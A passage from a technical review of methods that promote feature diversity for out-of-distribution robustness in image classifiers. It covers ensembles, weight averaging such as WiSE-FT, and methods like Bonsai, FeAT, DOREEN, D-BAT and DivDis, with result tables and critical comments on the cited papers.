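Under these formulas, adding spurious features can make a model worse. With p = 0.9, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features has t = 1.57. Averaging two such models that share their invariant features but no spurious ones gives t = 2.21, whereas a single model that gave equal weight to the same 5 invariant and 40 spurious features would have t = 1.42. The average does better because it counts each invariant feature twice. A model with only invariant features would never be wrong. The theory therefore supports spreading a fixed amount of reliance across more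 spurious features, but not necessarily relying on spurious features more.

The most important assumption is that broken features point to random classes, independently of each other. Even when p = 1, a spurious feature points to the correct class a third of the time, so on average it is uninformative but not misleading. Colour in Coloured MNIST violates this assumption because it points to the wrong class in 90% of test images. A change of camera that made every animal look brown would also violate it.

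### Many coloured patches

The earlier experiment with 32 coloured patches used the MultiColorMNIST dataset. The table adds results for other ensemble sizes and values of p, the probability that a patch takes a random colour at test time.

| Networks in the ensemble | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% |
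| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first four networks. To see which patches each network used, Lin and colleagues blacked out patches one at a time and measured how much the output changed. Networks that differed only in their random starting points relied on different patches, and the ensemble relied on more of them than either network did alone.

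The ensembles still made poor use of the patches. With p = 0.8, counting one vote per patch and ignoring the digit would give the right answer roughly 90% of the time, but an ensemble of 16 networks reached only 64.9%. Random starting points therefore produced some feature diversity, but much less than the data allowed.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Weight averaging gives a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. But it works only for networks whose weights are already close, such as those fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points often gives accuracy close to chance.

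When weight averaging does work, it is often more accurate out-of-distribution than output averaging. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on the features that the two models share. Averaging the outputs gives

½(w₁·Φ₁(x) + w₂·Φ₂(x))

whereas averaging the weights gives

¼(w₁ + w₂)·(Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x))

In the first formula, a feature that both models use counts twice as much as a feature that only one uses. In the second, it counts four times as much, because it appears twice in each bracket. Weight averaging therefore increases the influence of shared features. This helps if those features are mostly invariant and hurts if they are mostly spurious.

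For example, take two models with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features each, and let p = 0.9. If they share four invariant features and one spurious feature, the theory predicts 94.3% accuracy for each model, 98.3% for averaged outputs and 99.2% for averaged weights. If they shared one invariant feature and two spurious ones instead, the same formulas would predict higher accuracy for averaged outputs than for averaged weights.

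Lin and colleagues conjecture that real models share more of their invariant features than of their spurious ones. They reason that most models learn the few invariant features that exist, while each learns a different selection of the many spurious ones. They tested this indirectly by combining CLIP with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging the two models' weights worked better than averaging their outputs on variants of ImageNet, where both models had learned relevant features. It had no such advantage on datasets of places, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning had probably taught the second model little of use. The results fit the conjecture, but the experiments did not measure which features the models shared.

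### Combining CLIP with its fine-tuned copy

WiSE-FT combines CLIP with its fine-tuned copy by averaging their weights. CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet labels, by comparing each image with a text description of each class. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but less accurate on most of the shifted test sets. The table also includes BANG, a modified version of WiSE-FT by Lin and colleagues.

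| Test set | Pretrained CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | WiSE-FT | BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% | 54.8% |
| ObjectNet | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

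WiSE-FT beat both its parents on every test set. Part of the gain came from images that both parents had misclassified, as in the example of the brown dog. Some of these corrections could be accidental, because networks are non-linear and averaging their weights can change a prediction unpredictably. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues subtracted the images that both parents got right and the averaged model got wrong, about 0.5% of each dataset. A substantial number of corrections remained on all five shifted test sets.

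The adjustment may be too small because images that both parents classify correctly are often easy, and a random change is less likely to flip an easy prediction than a borderline one. The evidence that the parents use different features is also thin, consisting mainly of heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced each model.

On ImageNet-R, the net number of corrections was larger than WiSE-FT's gain over its better parent. WiSE-FT must therefore have lost accuracy on the images that only one parent classified correctly. Lin and colleagues attribute this loss to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was above 70%, but its accuracy was only 37%. The pretrained model's confidence was close to its accuracy.

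An overconfident model produces larger scores, so it can dominate the average. If the background model's scores in the dog example were all five times larger, they would be (2, 3, 0). The average with the fur model would then be (1.2, 1.5, 0.3), and the combined model would predict "cow".

BANG, short for balanced averaging, changes the fine-tuning to reduce overconfidence. It uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9. It also uses mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

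Some of that gain may have come from a better fine-tuned model, since the same changes raised its average accuracy from 53.8% to 56.6%. Lin and colleagues also tested the original fine-tuned model, giving it less weight when averaging it with the pretrained model. This reached 64.1%, so balance alone seems to explain more than half of the gain. However, they chose the weight separately for each test set, which makes the figure optimistic. BANG also increased the share of images on which the pretrained model was right, the fine-tuned model was wrong, and the combined model agreed with the pretrained one, from 10.6% to 13.4%.

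### Models built to use shape or texture

In WiSE-FT, the differences between the two models come from training. Jain and colleagues instead controlled the difference by restricting some models to edges and others to small patches. On STL-10, an edge model and a patch model made the best pair. On CIFAR-10, that pair reached 55.1% accuracy, while an edge model and an ordinary network reached 58.2%. The edge and patch models had less similar errors (the correlation between their correct answers was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the better pair). But the patch model alone was only 42.2% accurate, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary network. A model's accuracy can therefore matter more than how different its errors are from its partner's.

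Jain and colleagues also tested what happens when one model relies on a spurious feature. They tinted the labelled STL-10 images with a different colour for each class, then tested the models on images where the tint did not predict the class. The edge model, which receives little colour information, scored 56.0%, while the patch model scored 13.1%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Including models that relied on the tint made an ensemble less accurate than the edge model alone.

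A different way of combining the models, called co-training, worked better:

1. Train an edge model and a patch model on the labelled images.
2. Use both models to label a separate pool of images in which the tint does not predict the class.
3. Collect the labels in which each model is most confident, and train both models on all of them.
4. Repeat with a growing share of the pool.
5. Train an ordinary network on the final labels.

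The patch model rose to 55.3% when trained on both its own labels and the edge model's, but reached only 13.5% when trained on its own alone. The edge model's labels evidently made it rely less on the tint. But the final network scored 57.9%, almost the same as a network trained only on the edge model's labels (57.8%), so the patch model contributed very little.

Co-training helped more on CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a face was labelled male or female. In the labelled images, every woman was blond and no man was. The final network reached 92.0%, compared with 86.6% for one trained on the edge model's labels alone. In both experiments, the spurious feature was a colour, which suited the edge model, and the unlabelled images did not have the spurious correlation. Co-training may not work as well where neither condition holds.

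### Whether one larger model would do as well

An ensemble can be more robust than its members but no more robust than other models with the same in-distribution accuracy. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) tested whether ensembles have "effective robustness", meaning higher out-of-distribution accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy would predict.

One study compared ensembles of four networks with 137 single models trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. In a plot of the single models' errors on shifted test sets against their errors on ordinary ones, the points lay close to a line. The ensembles lay close to the same line, whether their members shared one architecture or came from several. A larger single network should therefore do about as well as an ensemble after the shift if the two have the same in-distribution accuracy.

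An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network had similar overall accuracy, and they improved on one ResNet-18 for many of the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. This also suggests that the ensemble provided no benefit that extra width could not.

Abe and colleagues' results make it hard to explain ordinary ensembles with Lin and colleagues' theory. In that theory, every model is almost perfect in-distribution, so any improvement from averaging appears only after the shift. Abe and colleagues did not find this kind of improvement, which is called effective robustness. One possible reason is that networks trained on the same data share most of their spurious features, as Shah and colleagues found when one feature was much simpler than the others. The test sets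 may also matter, because they contained newly collected images, images from another source, or synthetic corruptions such as blur and fog, and none was designed to break the link between a known spurious feature and the label.

WiSE-FT, by contrast, was only 0.4 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, but 9.2 points more accurate on the shifted test sets. However, pretrained CLIP was already much more robust than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest, so WiSE-FT may have got much of its robustness from that model. WiSE-FT was also more accurate than pretrained CLIP on the shifted sets, which is better evidence that combining the two models helped.

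### When forcing diversity does harm

If the members of an ensemble are too similar, an obvious remedy is to train them to give different predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found that this often backfires. Their analysis splits an ensemble's loss into two parts:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity of their predictions

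More diversity therefore helps only if it raises the members' average loss by less than the increase in diversity. Abe and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded diversity, which they measured in four ways. The reward improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. In 134 ensembles of large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% of cases and made no significant difference in another 29%. For an ensemble of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% under a moderate reward and to 70.2% under a strong one.

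Rewarding diversity can hurt ensembles of large networks because these networks are confident and correct on most images, where disagreement can only increase the loss. Suppose two networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.95. Both have a loss of 0.05, and so does their average. If a reward for diversity lowers one network's probability to 0.6, the members' average loss rises to 0.28. Diversity, which is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, rises from 0 to only 0.03, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.25. Small networks are wrong or uncertain more often, so they have more errors that disagreement could correct.

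Using different architectures avoids this problem, since each network can still train normally. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those that mixed architectures usually did better than those that used only one. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Abe and colleagues therefore recommend using better members, even if they are less diverse. Rewarding diversity also hurt performance on CIFAR-10.1, so the harm was not limited to in-distribution accuracy.

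These experiments changed the diversity of predictions, which is not the same as the diversity of features. In the brown dog example, the two models agree on every training photograph, although one relies on the background and the other on fur. Rewarding the models for disagreeing on these photographs would make at least one of them less accurate there, and would not necessarily make either use a new feature.

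## Methods that search for further features in rounds

A more direct way to obtain new features is to direct further training at what the first network missed. The methods in this section have two phases. The first phase collects as many predictive features as possible in one representation, whether they are invariant or spurious. The second phase usually freezes that representation and trains a last layer on it with an OOD objective such as V-REx to select among the features. Here, feature diversity means how much a model's features differ from one another, not how many there are.

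### Why collect the features first

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) proposed this plan in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* because OOD objectives are hard to optimise. They tried nine robust training methods on Coloured MNIST. Starting from random weights, all nine failed at each of five penalty strengths. Starting from an ERM-trained network helped, but the results varied erratically with the length of the ERM training, and too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

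V-REx fails from random weights because it penalises differences in loss between environments, and a network whose outputs are all close to zero has the same loss in every environment. A strong penalty therefore keeps the network near its starting point, before it has learned anything. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with IRMv1 in their two-layer network. They also analysed what IRMv1 does after ERM training. Its next step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one if ERM has learned both well, but it can weaken the invariant feature further if ERM has barely learned it.

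The penalties were also too weak to preserve a good solution. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods, starting each from a network that had learned only the digit's shape and using the strongest penalty available. Test accuracy still fell during training as the networks began to use colour. Freezing the representation limits this, because only the last layer can change.

### Bonsai

Zhang and colleagues named their algorithm Bonsai after the art of keeping trees small by constant trimming. It works as follows:

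1. Train a network with ERM, and stop when validation data show that it is starting to overfit.
2. Divide the training images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train a second network from random weights to minimise the larger of its average losses on the two groups.
4. For a third round, divide the images again according to the second network's mistakes, and train a third network on whichever of the four groups has the highest loss at each step.
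5. Train a final network that has one representation and a separate linear classifier for each round. Each classifier learns to reproduce the predictions of that round's network.
6. Keep this representation and train a new last layer on it.

Step 5 is a form of distillation. The classifiers are linear because more powerful ones could compute the features themselves and leave nothing useful in the representation.

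Coloured MNIST shows why step 3 leads to a new feature. A first network that relies on colour classifies about 85% of the training images correctly and the other 15% incorrectly. Colour is therefore always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so the second network cannot reduce the larger of the two groups' losses by using colour. It learns the digit's shape instead, which is right about 75% of the time in both groups.

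The second network would work on its own here, but only because the invariant feature is the second easiest to learn. Zhang and colleagues changed the noise levels so that shape predicted the label better than colour did. A method designed to use the second-easiest feature scored 70.9% on the original task and 51.0% on the changed one. V-REx, trained on Bonsai's merged features, scored 69.9% and 84.0%.

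Merging also helped on Camelyon17. The networks from the first three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% at the new hospital. A last layer trained on the merged features of the first two reached 78.2%. Adding the third round's features lowered this to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these features were weaker, and that it was harder to fit more features into a representation of the same size.

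The second phase contributed nothing on this dataset when settings were chosen with data from the training hospitals. Ordinary training of the last layer scored about 78%, as did IRMv1, V-REx and a third OOD objective. Training on earlier mistakes may not have contributed much either, since Zhang and Bottou later reached 76.5% by joining twenty networks that differed only in their random seeds. But Bonsai produces a single network, which takes much less compute to run than twenty.

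### FeAT

Feature augmented training, or FeAT, is Chen and colleagues' alternative. It keeps adding to one network instead of training several and merging them:

1. Train the network with ERM.
2. Put the images it classifies correctly into a retention set and the rest into an augmentation set.
3. Attach a new last layer to the existing representation, and train both on the loss below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round learns too little or damages the features from earlier rounds.
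5. Average the last layers from all the rounds.

In round k, the loss is

max over A of ℓ_A(w_k·Φ) + λ Σᵢ ℓ_Rᵢ(wᵢ·Φ)

The first term is the new last layer's highest average loss across the augmentation sets A, one of which is the whole training set. The second term measures the loss of each earlier last layer wᵢ on its retention set Rᵢ, using the current representation. This term rises if a feature that wᵢ relied on disappears from the representation. The setting λ controls the weight given to retention.

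Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with a lighter version of FeAT that stores only the latest round's sets and last layer. On Camelyon17, training took 56 minutes with ERM, 101 with FeAT and 215 with Bonsai.

| Round | Training accuracy | Accuracy on retained images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

The network seems to have switched from colour to shape and back. A training accuracy of 85% is what colour alone would give. The first round's mistakes are images on which colour is misleading, so they favour shape. The second round's mistakes are images on which shape is misleading, and colour is right on most of those.

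The method therefore needs a reliable rule for stopping. Chen and colleagues reject a round if its training accuracy and retention accuracy add up to less than 130%. Round 3 above totals 128.8%, so the rule correctly rejects it. In a version of the task where shape predicts the label better than colour, the third round is the one that works. It has 85.4% test accuracy and totals 134.1%, so the rule correctly accepts it. The threshold must lie between these two totals to handle both cases correctly, which leaves little room for error on a new dataset.

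FeAT's benefit on more realistic data varied. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, grouped by the people they mention. When the second phase was ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 55.5% with ERM features, 63.3% with Bonsai and 68.1% with FeAT. With Group DRO as the second phase, it was 69.5%, 70.2% and 71.3%, so richer features added little once training prioritised the worst group. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, FeAT's features did slightly worse than ERM's under ordinary training (33.1% against 33.6%).

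Bonsai did worse than ERM on several of these datasets, but Chen and colleagues limited how long it trained when merging its rounds. In their tests, Bonsai features scored 74.0% on Camelyon17 with ordinary training, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 78.2%, so comparisons between the two methods depend partly on who ran them.

### When the first round makes no mistakes

Bonsai and FeAT both use errors to find new features. If a spurious feature predicts almost every training label, there are hardly any errors to use. A model that used only the background in Waterbirds would get about 240 of the 4,795 training images wrong. If the background matched the bird in 99.9% of images, the model would get only about five wrong, and a network could memorise those.

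Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, prove that later rounds of FeAT just repeat ordinary training if the training loss is low enough. They count a prediction as correct if its loss is at most some threshold θ. If the average loss on N training examples is no more than θ/N, the total is no more than θ, so no single example can exceed the threshold. The augmentation set is then empty, all the images are in the retention set, and the FeAT loss reduces to a multiple of the ordinary training (ERM) loss.

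This condition is stricter than necessary. With two classes, a prediction is correct if its loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. For 50,000 images, the theorem would require an average loss below 0.000014. But the augmentation set is empty as soon as training accuracy reaches 100%, which can happen at a much higher average loss.

Zhang and colleagues argued that Bonsai needs no further rounds if its first round makes no errors on either the training or the validation images, because the features found are already perfectly predictive in every training environment. This is reasonable if the goal is to find a feature that is invariant across the training environments, but less satisfactory if the goal is to keep alternatives in case that feature fails later. In MNIST-CIFAR, for example, a network that ignores the vehicle has no other feature to use if the digit becomes uninformative.

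### The Vendi Score and the fall of diversity in training

A method that does not depend on errors needs another sign that features are missing. Leng and colleagues use the similarity between existing features, which they measure with the Vendi Score. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted this measure from ecology, where it corresponds to the effective number of species in a population.

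For n items, let K be an n × n matrix that contains the similarity of every pair, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

with 0 log 0 taken as 0. The eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1, so the sum is the entropy of a probability distribution. The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar.

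Here the items are features. Leng and colleagues run a small random sample of training images through the network, record each feature's values, and compare them between each pair of features. If there are two features and they are identical, every entry of K is 1, the eigenvalues of K/2 are 1 and 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is exp(0) = 1. If the two are unrelated, K has zeros off the diagonal, both eigenvalues of K/2 are ½, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2.

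| Similarity of the two features | Eigenvalues of K/2 | Vendi Score | Determinant of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The score does not measure whether features are useful. An untrained network with random weights computes many dissimilar features, and Leng and colleagues found that it scored close to the maximum. A high score is therefore meaningful only for a network that also predicts well.

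They trained a network on Coloured MNIST with ERM for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Every five epochs they measured the Vendi Score, froze a copy of the representation, and trained a last layer on it with V-REx. Diversity and OOD accuracy both rose briefly early in training, then declined. The number of distinct features soon stopped growing, while the copies of each became more alike. This fits Addepalli and colleagues' finding that networks compute simple features many times over, and Zhang and Bottou's suggestion that a network learns some features during training and later loses them.

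Two joined networks with different random starting points were more accurate than a single network of the same total width, but their diversity also fell throughout training. These results don't show that the loss of diversity caused the loss of accuracy. A quarter of the labels in this dataset do not match the digit, so a network trained for 1,000 epochs may also have memorised noise.

### DOREEN

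Leng and colleagues' method, DOREEN, trains several networks at the same time, with a penalty for computing similar features:

1. Start two or more networks with the same architecture from different random weights.
2. At each step, compute each network's ordinary training loss.
3. Run a random sample of training images through all the networks, and compute the similarity of every pair of features, both within and between networks.
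4. Add a penalty that is larger when the features are more similar, and update all the networks.
5. After training, concatenate the networks' features and pass them to the second phase.

In the theory, the penalty counts pairs of identical features. Suppose the first network already has a loss of 0.1, and a feature counts as informative if it gives a loss of at most 0.4 on its own. If the second network learns a new informative feature instead of copying one from the first, its loss is at most 0.3 higher. Learning the new feature is therefore better if the penalty for each copy is more than 0.3. This holds even when the first network makes no mistakes. But the proof only compares the lowest losses that each choice could reach, and does not show that gradient descent would find the new feature.

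A count of identical pairs provides no useful gradient for gradient descent, so the experiments use the determinant of K instead. Friedman and Dieng explain that the determinant is the square of the volume that the items span. It is 0 if any two items are identical, and larger when the items are less similar.

The paper's formula has the wrong sign. It defines the diversity loss as the determinant, adds it to the training loss with a weight α, and minimises the total. With a positive α, this would push the determinant towards 0 and make the features more alike. The loss is meant to make them more different, so it should fall as the determinant rises. One such loss is −log det K. For two features with similarity s, this equals −log(1 − s²), which is 0 for unrelated features, 0.29 at s = 0.5 and 1.66 at s = 0.9. It grows without limit as the features become identical. DOREEN's features had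 consistently higher Vendi Scores than ERM's, which suggests the experiments used the correct sign.

The similarity measure, a Gaussian function exp(−d²/2σ²) of the distance d between two features' values, also has problems. According to the supplement to *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026), a large σ makes all the similarities close to 1, which can make the calculation numerically unstable. Unless the features are first put on the same scale, the function also treats a feature and twice that feature as different, although they give a linear classifier the same information. And once a network has enough useful features to predict the labels, it could keep the penalty low by filling the rest of its representation with noise. According to the supplement, features unrelated to the label can also reduce OOD accuracy.

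### How the three methods compare

Leng and colleagues compared the methods on three versions of Coloured MNIST. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across three test sets, in which colour matches the label in 90%, 50% and 10% of images.

| Training data | Last layer | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT | DOREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (colour more reliable than shape) | Ordinary | 12.40% | 11.21% | 17.27% | 17.65% |
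| Original (colour more reliable than shape) | V-REx | 65.96% | 70.31% | 70.82% | 69.61% |
| Shape more reliable than colour | Ordinary | 73.75% | 70.95% | 76.05% | 76.16% |
| Shape more reliable than colour | V-REx | 81.20% | 82.61% | 84.70% | 85.60% |
| Colour always right | Ordinary | 10.00% | – | 9.87% | 18.62% |
| Colour always right | V-REx | 49.01% | – | 49.66% | 56.66% |

On the original task, diverse features alone did not help. With an ordinary last layer, every method stayed below 18%, far worse than guessing, because colour still predicted the training labels best and the last layer relied on it. With V-REx, the three methods gained 4 to 5 points over ERM features and came close to the 72% that Chen and colleagues measured for a network trained without colour. DOREEN did slightly worse than the other two.

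DOREEN's advantage appeared when colour always matched the label in training. Bonsai could not run, because its first round left no errors to train on, and FeAT did no better than ERM. DOREEN reached 56.66%, but a model that recognised every digit and ignored colour would score about 90%. The second phase was probably part of the problem. A model that used only colour would have the same loss in both training environments, so V-REx would not favour shape over colour.

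The penalty seems to matter. On the original task with V-REx, an ensemble without it scored 65.41%, no better than ERM features from one network. But WLD-Reg, an earlier method that makes features differ within a single network, scored 68.79%, so most of the gain may not require a second network.

Leng and colleagues probably reused the Coloured MNIST results that Chen and colleagues published in 2023 for ERM, Bonsai and FeAT, because the figures match to the second decimal place. They appear to have copied one FMoW figure incorrectly. They list 33.17% for FeAT with V-REx, but that is Bonsai's result, and Chen and colleagues reported 34.00% for FeAT. Using the original figure reduces DOREEN's lead over FeAT from 1.5 points to 0.6.

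On Camelyon17, the results depended much more on the last layer than on the method used to collect the features.

| Features | Last layer retrained with some data from the new hospital | V-REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.14% | 71.60% | 76.09% |
| Bonsai | 95.17% | 76.39% | 72.82% |
| FeAT | 95.28% | 75.12% | 80.41% |
| DOREEN | 96.90% | 78.00% | 81.69% |

Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer on a random part of the pooled images from the training hospitals and the new one. The column for the retrained layer therefore measures what the representations contain, not how well a model would do at a hospital absent from its training data. DOREEN's gain over ERM was 1.76 points, which removes about a third of the remaining errors. But ERM's features already supported 95% accuracy, as those who think ordinary training learns enough features would expect.

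Without data from the new hospital, DOREEN had the highest average with both V-REx and Group DRO. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 8 points, so its lead of 1 to 2 points over the next-best method could be due to chance. Its best result, 81.69%, was about 15 points below the result with the same features when the last layer was trained on the new hospital's images.

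## Training models to disagree, and the problem of choosing between them

DOREEN and Bonsai collect features in one representation and use a final layer to weight them. Another approach is to train several models that all fit the training data but use different features, and then choose between them. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, one model might learn to recognise cows and another to recognise grass. A single labelled photograph of a cow on sand would then show which model to keep. In this section, feature diversity means the extent to which the models in a set use different features.

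### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a set of models together and penalise pairs that respond to the same changes in the input. For models gᵢ and gⱼ, the penalty on a training example is

∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x)

where ∇g is the gradient of the model's highest class score with respect to the input x. The training loss is the sum of the models' ordinary losses plus λ times the penalties for all pairs. In MNIST-CIFAR, a model that uses only the digit has a gradient of zero on the vehicle's pixels, and a model that uses only the vehicle has a gradient of zero on the digit's. Their penalty is therefore zero, while two models that use the digit in the same way have a positive one.

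The main test used collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label in training. Ordinary networks relied on the simplest image, an MNIST digit, while the set of models trained with the penalty included some that used the other images. The paper also reports gains on photographs with misleading backgrounds and on unfamiliar image styles. An oracle picked the best model using labels from the new distribution, so the results show that the set contained a good model but don't show that someone could have found it without those labels.

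The penalty doesn't guarantee a new feature, because two models could use different pixels of the same digit. It needs no data beyond the training set, which is convenient but may also be a weakness. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested their own implementation of the penalty on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. With two models, worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble, though two models may be too few for this method.

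*Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu et al., 2023) applies a similar penalty between the attention heads of a single vision transformer (parallel units that each combine information from across the image). On Waterbirds, the penalty raised OOD accuracy only from 83.4% to 83.9% when the network used all its heads. Keeping only the best head gave 85.7% without the penalty and 88.0% with it, but choosing that head required labelled images from the new distribution.

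### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled data

Models that use different features, like the two in the brown dog example, may agree on every training image. Unlabelled images in which the features conflict can distinguish them. Two methods from 2022 use such images in different ways.

D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), trains models one after another. The first uses ERM. For a task with classes 0 and 1, the second minimises its ordinary training loss plus α times the average, over the unlabelled images, of

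−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0))

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is 3.92 if both models give 99% to the same class, and 0.02 if they give 99% to opposite classes.

Pagliardini and colleagues consider a case where two binary features always match the label in training. They prove that if the first model uses one feature, a second model trained to disagree with it will use the other, provided the unlabelled data contain new combinations of the features.

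The table shows the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT models. In the first three datasets, the simple feature always matched the label in training. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
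| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

The gains were largest where one known shortcut dominated, and almost zero on Office-Home, which has photographs and drawings of household objects. The source of the unlabelled data also mattered. When the unlabelled images paired digits with frogs, cats and other things instead of cars or trucks, accuracy on vehicles was only 8 points above chance. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if telling the unlabelled images from the training images is easier than learning a new feature. The second model could then use the digit in both sets of images and reverse its answer on the unlabelled ones.

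DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several last layers, or heads, at the same time. They point out that a model which always gives the opposite answer to another uses exactly the same features. DivDis therefore aims for statistically independent predictions instead of opposite ones. Its loss is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term is the heads' ordinary training loss. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the unlabelled images, which is zero if knowing one prediction does not help predict the other. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head cannot make its predictions independent of the others by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

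On the Waterbirds version without exceptions, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ, not just from having two to choose from. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. Its result on ordinary CelebA was weaker, at 55.0% in the worst group, whether its settings were chosen using group-labelled data or average accuracy. JTT, which retrains a network with more weight on its earlier mistakes, reached 81.1% when its settings were chosen using group-labelled data and 40.6% when they were chosen using average accuracy.

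### The mix of unlabelled images

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabelled data. The researchers characterise the data by the share of images in which the shortcut gives the correct label. In MNIST-CIFAR, this is the share of images that pair digits and vehicles as in training.

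To see why the mix matters, suppose the classes are balanced, the first model uses the digit, and the second correctly uses the vehicle. Suppose also that both models always assign 99% probability to the class they predict. The two penalties are then as follows.

| Images with the training pairing | D-BAT penalty | DivDis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 0.00 |
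| 100% | 3.92 | 0.60 |

A second model that copied the first would have a D-BAT penalty of 3.92 and a DivDis penalty of 0.60 whatever the mix. At 0%, the vehicle model has a much lower D-BAT penalty than a copy of the digit model, but the same DivDis penalty, because a model that always disagrees with the digit model is as predictable from it as one that always agrees. At 50%, the vehicle model minimises the DivDis penalty. The D-BAT penalty would be lower for a model that reversed every answer the digit model gave, although that model would get every training label wrong.

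Benoit and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear classifiers in two dimensions. D-BAT finds the correct classifier at a 0% mix, and DivDis, trained one model at a time, finds it at a 50% mix. Small networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR followed the same pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from each method's best mix. Changing α or adding models did not recover the lost accuracy. D-BAT can still be useful at other mixes. In their matching test, Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits and vehicles at random, which gives a 50% mix, and D-BAT reached 73.3%.

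As one remedy, Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two losses according to an estimate of the mix. But estimating the mix requires some knowledge of what the shortcut is and how often it fails, which is close to what the methods are supposed to discover.

### Architecture, pretraining and the number of models

Even suitable unlabelled data do not guarantee that any of the models will generalise. Benoit and colleagues prove this for models flexible enough to label the test images in any way. For a two-class test set of 1,000 images, there can be 1,999 such models that fit the training data but do no better than chance on the test set, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the test images. Diversity helps in practice only because architecture and pretraining make some of the possible models much more likely than others.

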